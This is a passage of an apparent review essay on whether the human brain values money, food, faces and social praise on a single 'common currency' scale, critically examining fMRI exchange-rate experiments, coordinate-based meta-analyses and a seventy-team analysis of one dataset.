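*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* cites this experiment as evidence for a common scale, and its matching lines are better evidence than the matching ranges that the review describes. Its weakness is that it relied on ratings. Nobody had to give up a taste to get warmth, so it didn't measure how much of one people would trade for the other. People may rate a warm sensation as "very pleasant" for warmth and a taste as "very pleasant" for a taste, much as a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant. Someone could give both the top rating and still choose the taste every time. If so, equal activity for equal ratings would mean unequal activity for equally preferred rewards, whereas Levy and Glimcher's condition requires equal activity for them.

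### Money and faces

Smith, Hayden and colleagues (2010), in *Distinct value signals in anterior and posterior ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, measured how much each participant valued seeing attractive faces relative to money. In the scanner, participants just looked at faces of varying attractiveness and at amounts of money that they had won or lost. In a separate task, they could give up some of their winnings to see attractive faces briefly. The amount each participant was willing to give up provided an exchange rate between faces and money.

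Smith and colleagues then found that activity toward the back of the vmPFC during the viewing predicted each person's relative value. A participant who would pay ten cents for a view would tend to have a stronger response to faces relative to money than one who would pay only two. Activity in the front part of the vmPFC rose with the attractiveness of the faces and with the amount of money, but was unrelated to how people traded one for the other.

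This design rules out some uninteresting explanations. Faces and banknotes look different to everyone, so their appearance can't explain why the responses vary with what each person will pay. A person with a generally strong BOLD signal will have a strong response to both rewards, which leaves the balance between the two responses unchanged.

But a correlation across people does not establish that any one of them has a common scale. Suppose three participants would pay 9, 6 and 3 cents for a view, and the view produces as much activity in them as 3, 2 and 1 cents. The neural exchange rate correlates perfectly with the behavioural one, but is three times too low for everyone. If this signal guided the first participant's choices, they would refuse to pay 4 cents for a view they would actually buy for 9.

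Walasek and Brown reject the common-currency hypothesis but report that the posterior vmPFC and OFC track the exchange rate between money and faces. That description is fair as long as "track" doesn't mean "equal". Smith and colleagues went further and concluded that people decide by comparing values in "a common, relative currency". Benjamin Hayden was one of those colleagues, but he and Niv later argued that the neighbouring OFC does not contain economic values at all.

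In the taste and warmth experiment, Grabenhorst and colleagues measured how pleasant a reward was while people were experiencing it. If Smith and colleagues are right that the front and back of the vmPFC play different roles, one tracking the experience and the other tracking what people would trade, a common scale for pleasantness may not be the scale people use to choose.

### Money and food

Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for money, food and water, in and out of the scanner. Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013), in *State Dependent Valuation*, used the same approach outside the scanner to study how hunger changes choices. Their experiment shows in detail how this approach yields an exchange rate.

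Participants first picked either chocolate candies or salted crackers as their food. They then made 750 choices in about an hour. In 450 of these, both options were of the same kind, such as a sure $2 or a 50 percent chance of $10. Levy and colleagues modelled the value of an option as:

value = p × X^α

Here p is the probability of winning, X is the amount, and α describes how quickly value grows with the amount. When α is 1, doubling the money doubles its value, but when α is 0.5, it takes four times as much money to double the value. Someone with an α of 0.5 would choose a 50 percent chance of $10 (worth 0.5 × √10, or 1.58) over a sure $2 (worth √2, or 1.41), but not a 50 percent chance of $4.50 (worth 1.06). Someone with an α of 1 would take both gambles. Researchers can therefore estimate each person's α for each type of reward from their choices.

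The other 300 choices were between a sure 50 cents and a chance of winning food or water. Suppose a person with an α of 0.5 for both money and candy is indifferent between the 50 cents and a 50 percent chance of 20 candies. The 50 cents is worth 0.71 on the money scale, and the gamble is worth 2.24 on the candy scale. Multiplying candy values by 0.32 therefore converts them to the money scale, so 5 candies are worth 50 cents and 20 are worth $2.

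Levy and colleagues caution that the scaling factor converts utilities and is not a price. If the same person had an α of 1 for money and was still indifferent between 5 candies and 50 cents, 20 candies would be worth only $1. Comparing exchange rates therefore requires the utility curves as well as the scaling factor.

At the end, the experimenters picked one choice of each type at random and carried it out. Participants then had to stay in the laboratory for two hours with nothing to eat or drink except what they had won. Otherwise they could have taken the money and bought candy at a shop. The rule seems to have worked, because participants typically valued the food and water at two to three times the market price.

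Levy and Glimcher put the values of money and food on one scale, using scaling factors from choices between different kinds of reward. They then looked for brain areas where the BOLD signal followed these converted values, and found that it did so for both money and food in part of the vmPFC.

A common scale requires equal activity for equally valued rewards, which a correlation with converted values does not establish. For example, if the values of food and money were each spread evenly between $0 and $4, a noiseless signal that rose half as fast for food as for money would still have a correlation of 0.83 with the converted values across all trials. A stricter test is to compare the signal's slopes for the two rewards after conversion, but a small experiment can estimate the difference only roughly.

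Neither experiment scanned people while they traded one kind of reward for another. Smith and colleagues' participants were only looking, while Levy and Glimcher's were choosing between two amounts of money or two amounts of food. In one way this strengthens the case for a common currency. Hayden and Niv accept that people can work out a common value when they have to, but these participants did not have to, and their brain activity still reflected exchange rates from other tasks. However, the experiments do not show what the vmPFC does when someone chooses between unlike rewards, which is when a common currency would be most useful.

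### Overlap without a demonstrated common scale in the striatum

Levy and Glimcher found that activity in the vmPFC and in an area of the striatum rose with the value of both money and food, but they found significant evidence of a common scale only in the vmPFC. These results are compatible because signals for money and food can overlap without sharing a scale.

The striatum may also have a common scale that the experiment was too noisy to detect. A significant result in one region and a non-significant result in another do not show that the regions differ. In a sample of 22 people, for instance, a correlation of 0.50 is significant (p ≈ 0.02) and one of 0.35 is not (p ≈ 0.11), but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. To show that the vmPFC has a common scale and the striatum does not, researchers would have to compare the two regions directly.

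The evidence for a common currency is therefore stronger for the vmPFC than for the striatum, although both regions are often said to carry it. Some evidence suggests that money and food share a scale in the vmPFC. Studies of the striatum, including Motoki and colleagues' work with books, have found overlap, but whether the values share a scale there is still an open question. The striatum might contribute separate values for food and money that the vmPFC then makes comparable. It might also use a common scale when rewards arrive, as Sripada's account of learning would require. Levy and Glimcher's analysis would not have tested this because it looked at offers.

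### Areas that mostly follow one kind of reward

Levy and Glimcher also found areas that responded mainly to one reward. The region of the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, mainly followed the value of food. The posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline, mainly followed the value of money. Activity in these areas correlated with activity in the shared areas of the vmPFC and striatum. Levy and Glimcher suggest that partly separate networks represent the value of each kind of reward and then converge on a shared network.

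This arrangement would suit an animal whose needs change, because a separate stage for food would let a missed meal raise the value of food without raising the value of everything else. It would also preserve the identity of the reward, which a single number for value would lose. The evidence for convergence is only suggestive, though, because a correlation between two areas does not show which influences the other, or whether a third drives both. An area with a clear slope for food and an uncertain one for money may also be less specialized than it appears, for the same statistical reason that makes the striatum hard to interpret.

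### From groups to individuals

The hypothesis is about individual brains, but most of these results describe groups. In a hypothetical experiment, every participant would trade a chocolate for $2, but a chocolate produces as much brain activity as $1 in half of them and as much as $3 in the other half. The average neural exchange rate would be $2, the same as the behavioural one, even though no participant has a common scale.

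Levy and colleagues studied hunger by testing 55 people once after lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. On average, people chose the gamble slightly more often when hungry, 49 percent of the time compared with 45 percent. This small average change concealed shifts in opposite directions. People who avoided risk after lunch tended to take more of it when hungry, while those who liked gambling after lunch tended to take less, so people differed less in how often they gambled when they were hungry.

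Exchange rates may also change with hunger. The average scaling factor for food was about 0.20 after lunch and 0.26 when people were hungry. The evidence is borderline, and the paper gives the p-value as 0.06 in one place and 0.037 in another. The factor for water did not change significantly. If the change for food is real, it is large enough to distort an exchange-rate test. If an experimenter measured someone's scaling factor after lunch but scanned them hungry, the brain would seem to overvalue food by 30 percent even if it used a perfect common scale. Levy and Glimcher reduced this problem by testing people hungry both in and out of the scanner, but four hours without food does not make people equally hungry every time.

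The method cannot produce an exchange rate for some people. In the hungry session, 14 percent of participants always chose the chance of food over the 50 cents, and 4 percent always chose the money. Someone who always chooses the food prefers even a 13 percent chance of ten candies to 50 cents. This sets a lower limit on what candy is worth to them but no upper limit, so there is no rate to compare with brain activity.

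Small samples make these problems worse, because a correlation across few people is imprecise. Motoki and colleagues ended up with 27 people. In a study with 22 participants, a measured correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.10 to 0.76. The neural exchange rate would be almost useless for predicting what a particular person would trade if the true correlation were 0.10, but a fairly good guide if it were 0.76. An analysis that follows each person's own values over hundreds of trials can be more informative about individuals, but it still needs enough people to show that the result is not peculiar to a few of them.

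### Money as the common term

Almost all of these experiments involve money. Chib and colleagues measured how much people would pay for food and trinkets, and the two exchange-rate experiments compared money with faces and money with food. Only Grabenhorst and colleagues compared two rewards without involving money, and they asked people to rate the rewards rather than trade one for the other.

This matters because money is already a common currency, which people have used since childhood to compare unlike things. Someone who sees a snack may think of its price. If vmPFC activity followed that price, it would rise with the dollar value the person placed on snacks, trinkets and gambles. The brain would then have a common scale for things that people buy, but perhaps only because they had learned to put prices on them. We would learn little from the result about how a rat compares sugar with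 stimulation, or how a person chooses between sleep and company.

The way experimenters display rewards can make brain responses to them look more alike. In Levy and colleagues' 2013 experiment, each amount appeared both as a number and as a partial picture of a banknote, a packet of candy or crackers, or a bottle of water. A region that responded to how much of the picture was visible would produce overlap between all three rewards without representing value. Its activity would be less likely to match exchange rates that differ from person to person, since everyone sees the same pictures. This is another reason to give the exchange-rate experiments more weight than those that tested only for overlap.

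Participants in the 2013 experiment chose between money and food and between money and water, but never between food and water. Comparing food with water directly would reduce the role of money. If a candy is worth 10 cents to someone and 100 millilitres of water is worth 50 cents, a common scale implies that they would trade five candies for the water. If their choices gave a different rate, the money values could not reflect a single underlying scale. If the rates agreed, and activity in the vmPFC was equal for five candies and 100 millilitres of water, the signal would be much harder to attribute to prices.

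## What the meta-analyses pooled and found

A typical brain-imaging experiment scans around twenty people, so a single study can easily miss a real effect or exaggerate it. Researchers have therefore pooled many studies in meta-analyses. In medicine, a meta-analysis usually averages the size of an effect, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure, but brain-imaging articles seldom provide the data needed to do this. They usually list only the coordinates of peaks, the points where the statistical effect was strongest. A coordinate-based meta-analysis uses these lists to test whether peaks from different studies lie closer together than expected by chance.

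### From peaks to percentages

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, applied this method to 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants and 3,933 peaks. The median study had 17 participants. They included a study only if activity somewhere in the brain rose or fell with subjective value, and if there was evidence of that value independent of the brain data, such as choices, ratings or people's preference for more money over less. They rejected one result because its researchers had inferred how rewarding a face was from activity in the striatum. They also left out physical pain and drugs, which have large literatures of their own.

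For each study, Bartra and colleagues drew a sphere with a radius of 10 mm around every peak. Each voxel inside a sphere scored 100 for that study and each voxel outside scored 0. They then averaged the scores across studies:

score at a voxel = 100 × (studies with a peak within 10 mm) ÷ (studies in the analysis)

In a meta-analysis of four studies, for example, the first might have peaks 4 mm and 7 mm from a given voxel, the second might have one 9 mm away, and the nearest peaks in the other two might be 15 mm and 30 mm away. The voxel scores 50 because two of the four studies have a peak nearby. The first study's second peak doesn't raise the score, so a study that reports many peaks can't dominate the result.

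Some peaks would fall close together by luck, so the next step is a permutation test. In each round, a computer scatters each study's peaks at random and recalculates the scores. Because peaks occur more often in gray matter, where the cell bodies of neurons are, Bartra and colleagues placed the random peaks there equally often. The computer then records the largest cluster of high scores, measured by adding up the scores of its voxels. After 5,000 rounds, a real cluster counts as significant if fewer than 5 percent of the rounds produced one as large.

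The score measures where researchers reported effects, not how large the effects were. If the BOLD signal rises by 0.5 percent per dollar in one study and 0.05 percent in another, but both report a peak at the same point, each contributes 100 to the score.

### Rising and falling with value

Of the 206 studies, 200 reported positive effects, meaning more activity for better outcomes, and 77 reported negative effects, meaning more activity for worse ones. Most of the 77 also reported positive effects, in different parts of the brain or different comparisons. The table gives the highest score in each region, first as a percentage of the 200 studies and then as a percentage of the 77.

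| Region | Positive effects | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| Left striatum | 42.0 | 14.3 |
| Right striatum | 40.5 | 15.6 |
| vmPFC | 23.5 | no significant cluster |
| Left anterior insula | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| Right anterior insula | 16.0 | 24.7 |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | 13.5 | no significant cluster |

Positive peaks clustered more densely than negative ones in the ventral striatum, the vmPFC and the posterior cingulate cortex. No region showed the reverse.

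The score of 23.5 for the vmPFC means that 47 of the 200 studies reported a positive effect within 10 mm of its highest-scoring point. This is far above chance. The studies reported an average of 19 peaks each, and 19 peaks scattered evenly through the brain would put at least one within 10 mm of a given point only about 3 percent of the time. A sphere of that radius is small compared with the vmPFC, which helps explain why the score seems low for a region that is supposed to be central to valuation. When Bartra and colleagues counted peaks anywhere in the vmPFC, they found them in 56 percent of the studies with positive effects and 16 percent of those with negative effects.

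Small samples also keep the scores down. Jauhar, Fortea and colleagues (2021), in *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward*, used a method that does estimate effect sizes. When people received money, the average response in the medial frontal cortex was 0.44 standard deviations above zero. A study of 17 people that applied a common threshold (p < 0.001) would detect an effect of that size at a given point only about 6 percent of the time. The coordinates therefore cannot show whether a score of 23.5 reflects a value signal in nearly everyone's vmPFC or one that many people lack.

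### Value or salience

The insula appears in both columns of the table. One explanation is that it responds to how much an outcome matters, whether good or bad. Suppose activity in a region is 0 when nothing happens, 1 when someone wins or loses $5, and 2 when they win or lose $10. Plotted against value, this response is U-shaped. Researchers often take such a response as a sign of salience, which is how strongly an event attracts attention or causes arousal. In an experiment with only wins, activity in the region rises with value and looks like a value signal. In an experiment with only losses, activity falls as outcomes improve from −$10 to 0.

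Bartra and colleagues tested for a U-shaped response by separating comparisons between rewards from comparisons between penalties. Of 127 studies of rewards, 126 reported positive effects. Of 37 studies of penalties, 32 reported negative effects and 10 reported positive ones. In the anterior insula and parts of the striatum, positive effects clustered for rewards and negative effects for penalties, as expected if the response is U-shaped. The vmPFC did not show this combination.

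The striatum thus met the criteria for both value and salience. One possible reason is that its activity rises with the size of both wins and losses, but more steeply for wins. If activity rises by 2 units for each dollar won and by 1 unit for each dollar lost, winning $5 produces 10 units and losing $5 produces 5. A direct comparison of wins with losses would then suggest a value signal, even though larger losses produce more activity. Another possibility is that different parts of the striatum respond differently. The positive peaks lay about 5 mm further forward and 3 mm lower than the negative ones, and only the front of the ventral striatum showed mainly positive effects.

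Negative effects in the striatum also depended on timing. In the monetary incentive delay task, a cue shows participants how much they can win or lose, and they then press a button quickly to win the money or avoid the loss. Bartra and colleagues found 11 studies that reported negative effects while people were waiting to respond in this task or a similar one. In nine of the 11, a negative effect peaked near the same point in the right striatum, where activity was higher when more money was at risk. By contrast, negative effects did not cluster in the striatum when outcomes arrived.

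One explanation is that a threatened loss and a possible win, unlike a neutral cue, both give people a reason to get ready to press. But nine out of 11 overstates how common the effect is, because Bartra and colleagues chose these 11 studies from those that had reported a negative effect somewhere in the brain, which leaves out any anticipation studies that found none.

This makes it risky to infer from striatal activity that someone likes something. Bartra and colleagues cite an analysis by Dan Ariely and Gregory Berns of 1,351 imaging studies, 68 of which involved reward. Activation in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, raised the odds ninefold that a study involved reward. Because rewards were rare in that collection, the probability rose only from 5 percent to about 32 percent. Bartra and colleagues think the inference can be defended for narrowly defined areas at the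 front of the ventral striatum, but not for the striatum as a whole.

The vmPFC looks more like a value region, but there is little evidence on how it responds to penalties. Only ten studies reported positive effects for penalties anywhere in the brain, so Bartra and colleagues could not rule out that vmPFC activity rises with rewards and stays flat for penalties. Such a signal could not help someone choose between a $10 fine and a $100 fine. Experiments that vary value and salience separately can test this more directly than a meta-analysis.

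### Choosing and receiving

A common currency for choice has to be active while people are considering their options. Bartra and colleagues therefore compared 27 studies of brain activity during decisions with 140 studies of activity when people received an outcome. The highest score in the vmPFC was 48.1 for decisions (13 of 27 studies) and 24.3 for outcomes (34 of 140). Peaks appeared somewhere in the vmPFC in 81 percent of the decision studies and 51 percent of the outcome studies, a significant difference. The striatum showed no such difference.

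These figures fit the view that the vmPFC values options before people choose. Sripada's account of a currency for learning would also predict the activity on receipt, although a region that only registered pleasure would show it too. There were far fewer decision studies, so the 48.1 figure is much less precise than the 24.3.

Smith and colleagues had proposed that the back of the vmPFC follows what people would trade and the front follows what they are experiencing. In the pooled data, the main decision peak was indeed 6 mm behind the main outcome peak. However, Bartra and colleagues found that a peak's position within the vmPFC did not predict whether it came from the decision or the outcome stage.

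### Money and primary rewards

Bartra and colleagues compared 82 studies in which people received money with 33 in which they received primary rewards, which people can enjoy on the spot. They counted drinks, smells, music, attractive faces and arousing pictures as primary rewards, but left out signals of social approval. Both kinds of reward produced clusters of positive peaks in the striatum and the vmPFC. In the vmPFC, the highest score was 26.8 for money and 36.4 for primary rewards. Again, they could not tell the two kinds apart by the positions of their peaks.

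Parts of the striatum had denser peaks for money than for primary rewards, and no area showed the reverse. Bartra and colleagues suggest that the money was worth more, since participants might pay almost nothing for a squirt of juice. This is plausible, but it assumes that striatal activity depends on how much a reward is worth, regardless of its kind, which is close to the claim that needs testing. The scores cannot test that claim because they do not include how much participants valued the juice or the money.

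Finally, Bartra and colleagues looked for voxels that passed five tests. Positive effects had to be denser than negative ones, and they had to cluster at the time of decision, at the time of receipt, for money and for primary rewards. Two clusters passed, one in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain and the other in the vmPFC. Their volumes were 4.0 and 3.6 cubic centimetres, each slightly smaller than one of the 10 mm spheres.

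The five tests shared studies, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than passing five independent tests. The money and primary-reward studies all belonged to the outcome group, and the outcome studies all contributed to the comparison of positive with negative effects. The money and primary-reward tests also used only responses at receipt. Two vmPFC voxels could therefore both pass even if, during choice, one tracked the value of food and the other the value of money. The common-currency hypothesis requires overlap during choice, and the only evidence of it in the five-way test is a cluster from an analysis that pooled decisions of every kind.

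The posterior cingulate cortex had more positive than negative effects and a significant cluster for money. However, it narrowly missed the significance threshold at the decision stage (p = 0.067) and had no significant cluster for primary rewards. These nonsignificant results are only weak evidence that the region lacks a general value signal, particularly with just 27 decision studies.

The broad map does not depend on the particular studies that Bartra and colleagues picked. They compared it with a map from Neurosynth, a program that automatically collects coordinates from articles that use a given word often. For "reward", Neurosynth produced a very similar map from 203 articles, only 44 of which were in Bartra and colleagues' collection.

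### Two smaller collections

Levy and Glimcher's meta-analysis in *The root of all value* was much simpler. They took one peak for value from each of thirteen studies and marked them on a single brain. The peaks lay close together in the vmPFC and OFC, although the studies used different tasks and rewards. However, the analysis covered only this part of the brain, which guaranteed some of the closeness and meant that it could not have revealed a tighter cluster elsewhere.

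Levy and Glimcher concluded that this area tracks value "on a common currency", but the peaks show only that the activations overlap. Their evidence for a common scale came from the two exchange-rate experiments with faces and food.

Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, objected that searching for studies of "reward", as Bartra and colleagues had done, brings in studies of pleasant feedback, attractiveness and other things besides value. They included only studies that measured willingness to pay with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Their search returned 8,065 results, from which they kept 24 studies with 731 participants and 190 peaks. Their method replaces each peak with a blurred cloud, densest in the middle, rather than a sharp-edged sphere, to allow for uncertainty about the peak's true position.

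Activity rose with bids in six clusters. The largest by far was in the vmPFC, where 17 of the 24 studies (71 percent) contributed peaks. Only five studies contributed to the left ventral striatum cluster and four to the right. The vmPFC percentage is much closer to Bartra and colleagues' results for decisions than to their overall score of 23.5. Bidding is a kind of decision, so the two meta-analyses agree better than they appear to when only their overall figures are compared.

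The remaining clusters were in the right insula and two areas towards the side of the right frontal lobe. Newton-Fenner and colleagues link the insula activity to the uncertainty of the auction. Salience could also explain it, because people pay more attention to things they badly want. When nearly all the items are desirable, a U-shaped salience response rises with the bid, as a value signal does.

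Sixteen of the studies scanned people while they bid, and eight collected the bids at another time. The vmPFC and neighbouring OFC were the only areas where both groups of studies had significant clusters. Newton-Fenner and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may be the main region for subjective value. The overlap doesn't show that the vmPFC tracks value automatically, because participants in several of the eight studies were still making choices in the scanner. In one of these, by Grueschow and colleagues, medial prefrontal activity followed value when people decided whether to buy but not when they made a perceptual judgement.

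A comparison of food with other goods would be more useful for testing the common-currency hypothesis. In an earlier conference abstract on the 24 studies, Newton-Fenner and colleagues reported no difference between food and other goods, but the published article does not include that comparison. The abstract also reported no difference between bids made inside and outside the scanner, whereas the article reported three areas that differed, so the food result needs confirmation. Even if it is confirmed, the signal could still depend on learned prices, because every participant expressed value in money. The experiment by Chib and colleagues with snacks, trinkets and gambles could have helped, but Newton-Fenner and colleagues used only its map for trinkets.

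In a separate 2014 meta-analysis, John Clithero and Antonio Rangel similarly found that the vmPFC, ventral striatum and posterior cingulate cortex were central to value across tasks and kinds of reward.

### What overlapping peaks leave open

These meta-analyses make it very unlikely that the link between value and the vmPFC is an accident of a few experiments. They establish overlap only in a loose sense, because two peaks almost 20 mm apart can both count towards the score of a voxel halfway between them. Each peak also comes from a group of people whose brains differ in shape and whose images researchers have stretched to fit a standard brain.

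Most of the overlap between money and primary rewards comes from comparing different people, because only four studies contributed data on both, while 78 contributed data only on money and 29 only on primary rewards. The pooled peaks could also look the same if juice and money engaged separate neurons, and Bartra and colleagues acknowledge that methods with finer resolution might separate signals that seem identical in their data.

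A list of peaks contains even less information about a shared code, because each peak is a single point and cross-decoding needs the pattern around it. Coordinates also cannot test for a common scale, because they omit the effect sizes that the exchange-rate test compares. Adding more studies would locate the overlap more precisely but would not reveal the exchange rate.

### Results that nobody reports

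Researchers expect to find value signals in the vmPFC and striatum, so they often search there with a more lenient threshold than elsewhere. A meta-analysis that included those results would partly measure where researchers had looked. Bartra and colleagues excluded results from searches of chosen regions, and so did Newton-Fenner and colleagues. Bartra and colleagues recommended the two five-way clusters as places for others to search, and later made their maps public. A study that looks only inside those clusters may find a value signal there, but it cannot provide independent evidence of where the signal is located.

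Unpublished studies are harder to account for. Bartra and colleagues cite an argument that publication bias inflates the size of effects more than it distorts their location. This is reasonable if journals reject studies that find nothing anywhere in the brain. But if researchers or journals also favour results in the expected places, studies with strong effects elsewhere may go unpublished, and the published peaks will agree more closely than the full set of results would.

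Jauhar and colleagues checked whether small studies in their analysis of monetary reward reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. They found this pattern at four of the twelve main peaks, and two more were borderline. The clearest case was the peak in the striatum while people anticipated money, one of the field's best-known findings. The pattern may have other causes, such as small studies using different tasks, but the estimated effect of 0.42 at that peak could well be too large.

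To test whether unpublished studies could change their results, Newton-Fenner and colleagues added imaginary studies with no real effect to their data. They started from an estimate that up to 30 imaging studies go unpublished for every 100 published, which suggests about seven missing studies for their 24. Every cluster except the one in the right insula survived when they added seven. A few unpublished studies that found no effect would therefore not overturn the vmPFC result, although this test assumes that the published studies reported their data fairly.

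### Seventy analyses of one experiment

Even a study reported fully and honestly presents only one of many possible analyses. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave the same brain scans to seventy research teams to find out how much the choice of analysis matters. The 108 participants had been scanned while accepting or rejecting gambles with equal chances of winning one amount and losing another. According to *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, possible gains ranged from $10 to $40 for half the participants and from $5 to $20 for the other half, while possible losses ranged from $5 to $20 for everyone.

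The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses using their usual methods and answer yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. The table shows the percentage of teams that answered yes to each of the six hypotheses about the vmPFC and ventral striatum.

| Hypothesis | Gains of $10–40 | Gains of $5–20 |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with the possible gain | 37.1 | 21.4 |
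| Ventral striatum activity rises with the possible gain | between 21.4 and 37.1 | between 21.4 and 37.1 |
| vmPFC activity falls as the possible loss grows | 84.3 | between 21.4 and 37.1 |

The other three hypotheses concerned the amygdala, a region often associated with fear, and only 5.7 percent of teams answered yes to each.

The most consistent result was that vmPFC activity fell as the possible loss grew, which 59 of the 70 teams found in the group with larger possible gains. A value signal should fall in this way, whereas a U-shaped salience signal should rise. The result helps fill the gap in the evidence on penalties that Bartra and colleagues described, although these losses were part of a gamble and not penalties on their own.

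The results for gains were much less consistent. From the same scans, 26 teams would have reported that vmPFC activity rose with gains of $10 to $40, and 44 would have reported no significant effect. The experiment could have added a vmPFC peak to a coordinate-based meta-analysis or added none, depending on which team had analysed it.

Researchers expected more teams to find the vmPFC effect. *Model-based fMRI giveth and taketh away*, a blog post by one of the teams, reports that the final price in a betting market among team members implied that 81 percent of teams would find it for the larger gains. Only 37 percent did. For the smaller gains, the market price implied 75 percent, and the actual figure was 21 percent. People who expect a region to respond so reliably may be more likely to question an analysis in which it does not.

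The teams' statistical maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. For each hypothesis, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found a large group of teams whose full maps were strongly correlated, even though some of those teams answered yes and others no. This is partly because a threshold can turn a small difference in strength into the difference between an effect and no effect. But about as much disagreement remained when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold and region definitions to every team's map, so differences between the maps also mattered. For example, some maps were smoother than others, and these were more likely to lead to a yes.

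Seven teams' maps for larger gains showed the opposite pattern to most of the other teams' maps. Four of the seven had used models that did not properly separate the effect of a larger gain from the general effect of doing the task.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues then pooled the full maps instead of the peaks. The combined maps supported the effect of gains in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum for the group with smaller gains, and the effect of losses in the vmPFC for both groups. Only 21 percent of teams had accepted one of these vmPFC hypotheses, so counting yes answers can hide an effect that is present in many of the maps. Bartra and colleagues had recommended pooling full maps because it can detect weak but consistent effects.

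Pooling separate experiments adds participants, but these seventy maps all come from the same 108 people. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops methods for pooling analyses of the same data, and it assumes that every analysis is correct. That assumption can fail, as it did for the four teams whose models were faulty.

Pooling studies also cannot correct for a variable that most of them leave out. *Model-based fMRI giveth and taketh away* reports two analyses. When the model included only gains and losses, activity in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with larger gains. Both effects disappeared when the researchers added a measure of how predictable each person's decision was, which equals −1 when the person is equally likely to accept or reject a gamble and 0 when the answer is certain. They consider the second analysis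 more accurate, and *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients* reports signals for both value and predictability in the same data. The original effects could still be real, because a very large gain makes a gamble more valuable and the decision to accept it more predictable, and the model may have attributed the shared effect of value and predictability to neither. But if most teams modeled only gains and losses, as the researchers in the first paper expected, the map pooled from their studies could not show whether vmPFC activity tracked value or predictability.

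## Whether social rewards share the signal

Bartra and colleagues left social approval out of their comparison of money with primary rewards, so their meta-analysis, the largest on value, offers little evidence on whether praise and money share a signal. The evidence comes from smaller studies that test very different rewards. Researchers use "social reward" for a smile, a compliment, a thumbs-up and a good reputation, and *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (2020) notes that the term lacks a clear definition. Other experiments study money that goes to someone else.

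Social rewards might engage the same value neurons as money, with other parts of the brain supplying information about people. Or the brain might have separate neurons for social value, mixed in with the neurons for money. A scan would show overlap in either case, as with food and money.

### Money and a good reputation

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people on two days. In the first session, participants picked one of three cards on each trial and won 0, 30 or 60 yen. The experimenters fixed the total for each block of eight trials in advance to compare high, low and no winnings. Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that other people would judge them. In the second session, they read what they believed were these people's impressions of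 them, which the experimenters had chosen beforehand. They also read impressions of other people, as a check on whether pleasant words are rewarding in themselves.

Activity in the striatum rose with both winnings and praise. The overlap was clearest in the left caudate nucleus and the left putamen, two of the striatum's main parts. Izuma and colleagues took this as support for a "common neural currency". *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008), a commentary in the same issue, drew on this experiment and another on social status to describe a common reward signal.

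Nine years later, Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, reanalyzed the same scans to look for a shared code. They compared the pattern of activity across voxels for high winnings with the pattern for high praise. In the left caudate, the two patterns had a significant average correlation of 0.069 (p = 0.019). Both rewards had also activated the left putamen, but the patterns there were not significantly correlated (p = 0.43), so the overlap in that region may come from separate neurons.

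Cross-decoding gave a similar result for the left caudate. A model trained to distinguish high winnings from no winnings also distinguished high praise from no praise with 59.9 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. It was no more accurate on money. A model trained on praise had 55.3 percent accuracy on money.

A correlation of 0.069 means that one pattern accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. Wake and Izuma infer that only a small share of neurons respond to both rewards, and cite an experiment in which 6 percent of striatal neurons in monkeys carried information about both juice and pictures of other monkeys. But noise also lowers correlations, so even a fully shared code could produce a small correlation if the scanner measured it badly.

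It is less clear whether the shared code represents value or excitement. High winnings and high praise are both more exciting than nothing, so a model could have learned to detect excitement. Bartra and colleagues had also found signs of salience in parts of the striatum. Training a model to separate wins from equally large losses, and then testing it on compliments and insults, would remove most of the difference in excitement.

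Another of Wake and Izuma's results is a further reason for caution. In all four parts of the striatum they examined, the pattern for receiving high praise also resembled the pattern for seeing someone else receive little praise. They suggest participants may have enjoyed seeing the other person do badly. In two of these parts, however, the pattern for other people's low praise did not reliably match itself from one run to the next. It is odd for a pattern to match another one better than it matches itself, and correlations this small may partly reflect something other than reward.

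Wake and Izuma also searched the rest of the striatum and found similar patterns for money and praise in the nucleus accumbens on both sides. They looked for places that passed three tests at p < 0.05: the money pattern and the praise pattern each had to repeat across runs, and the two had to resemble each other. They put the probability of passing all three by chance at 0.05³, or 0.0125 percent. But both patterns had already repeated in every part of the striatum they had examined, and where both patterns repeat without a shared code, the probability of passing is close to 5 percent. They also required at least 50 adjoining voxels, which makes a false result less likely, but the finding still needs to be tested in a new sample.

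### Waiting for approval or a coin

Researchers have since adapted the monetary incentive delay task to reward quick button presses with smiles and other social rewards. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (2024) reports that social and monetary incentives activated overlapping areas, including the ventral striatum and part of the OFC. In *Your smile won't affect me* (2023), the ventral striatum responded while people waited for happy faces but not while they waited for pictures of wallets with coins. Participants had rated the faces as more rewarding than the wallets, so the common-currency hypothesis would predict this difference. However, the response covered only two voxels on the right and three on the left, so the evidence is weak.

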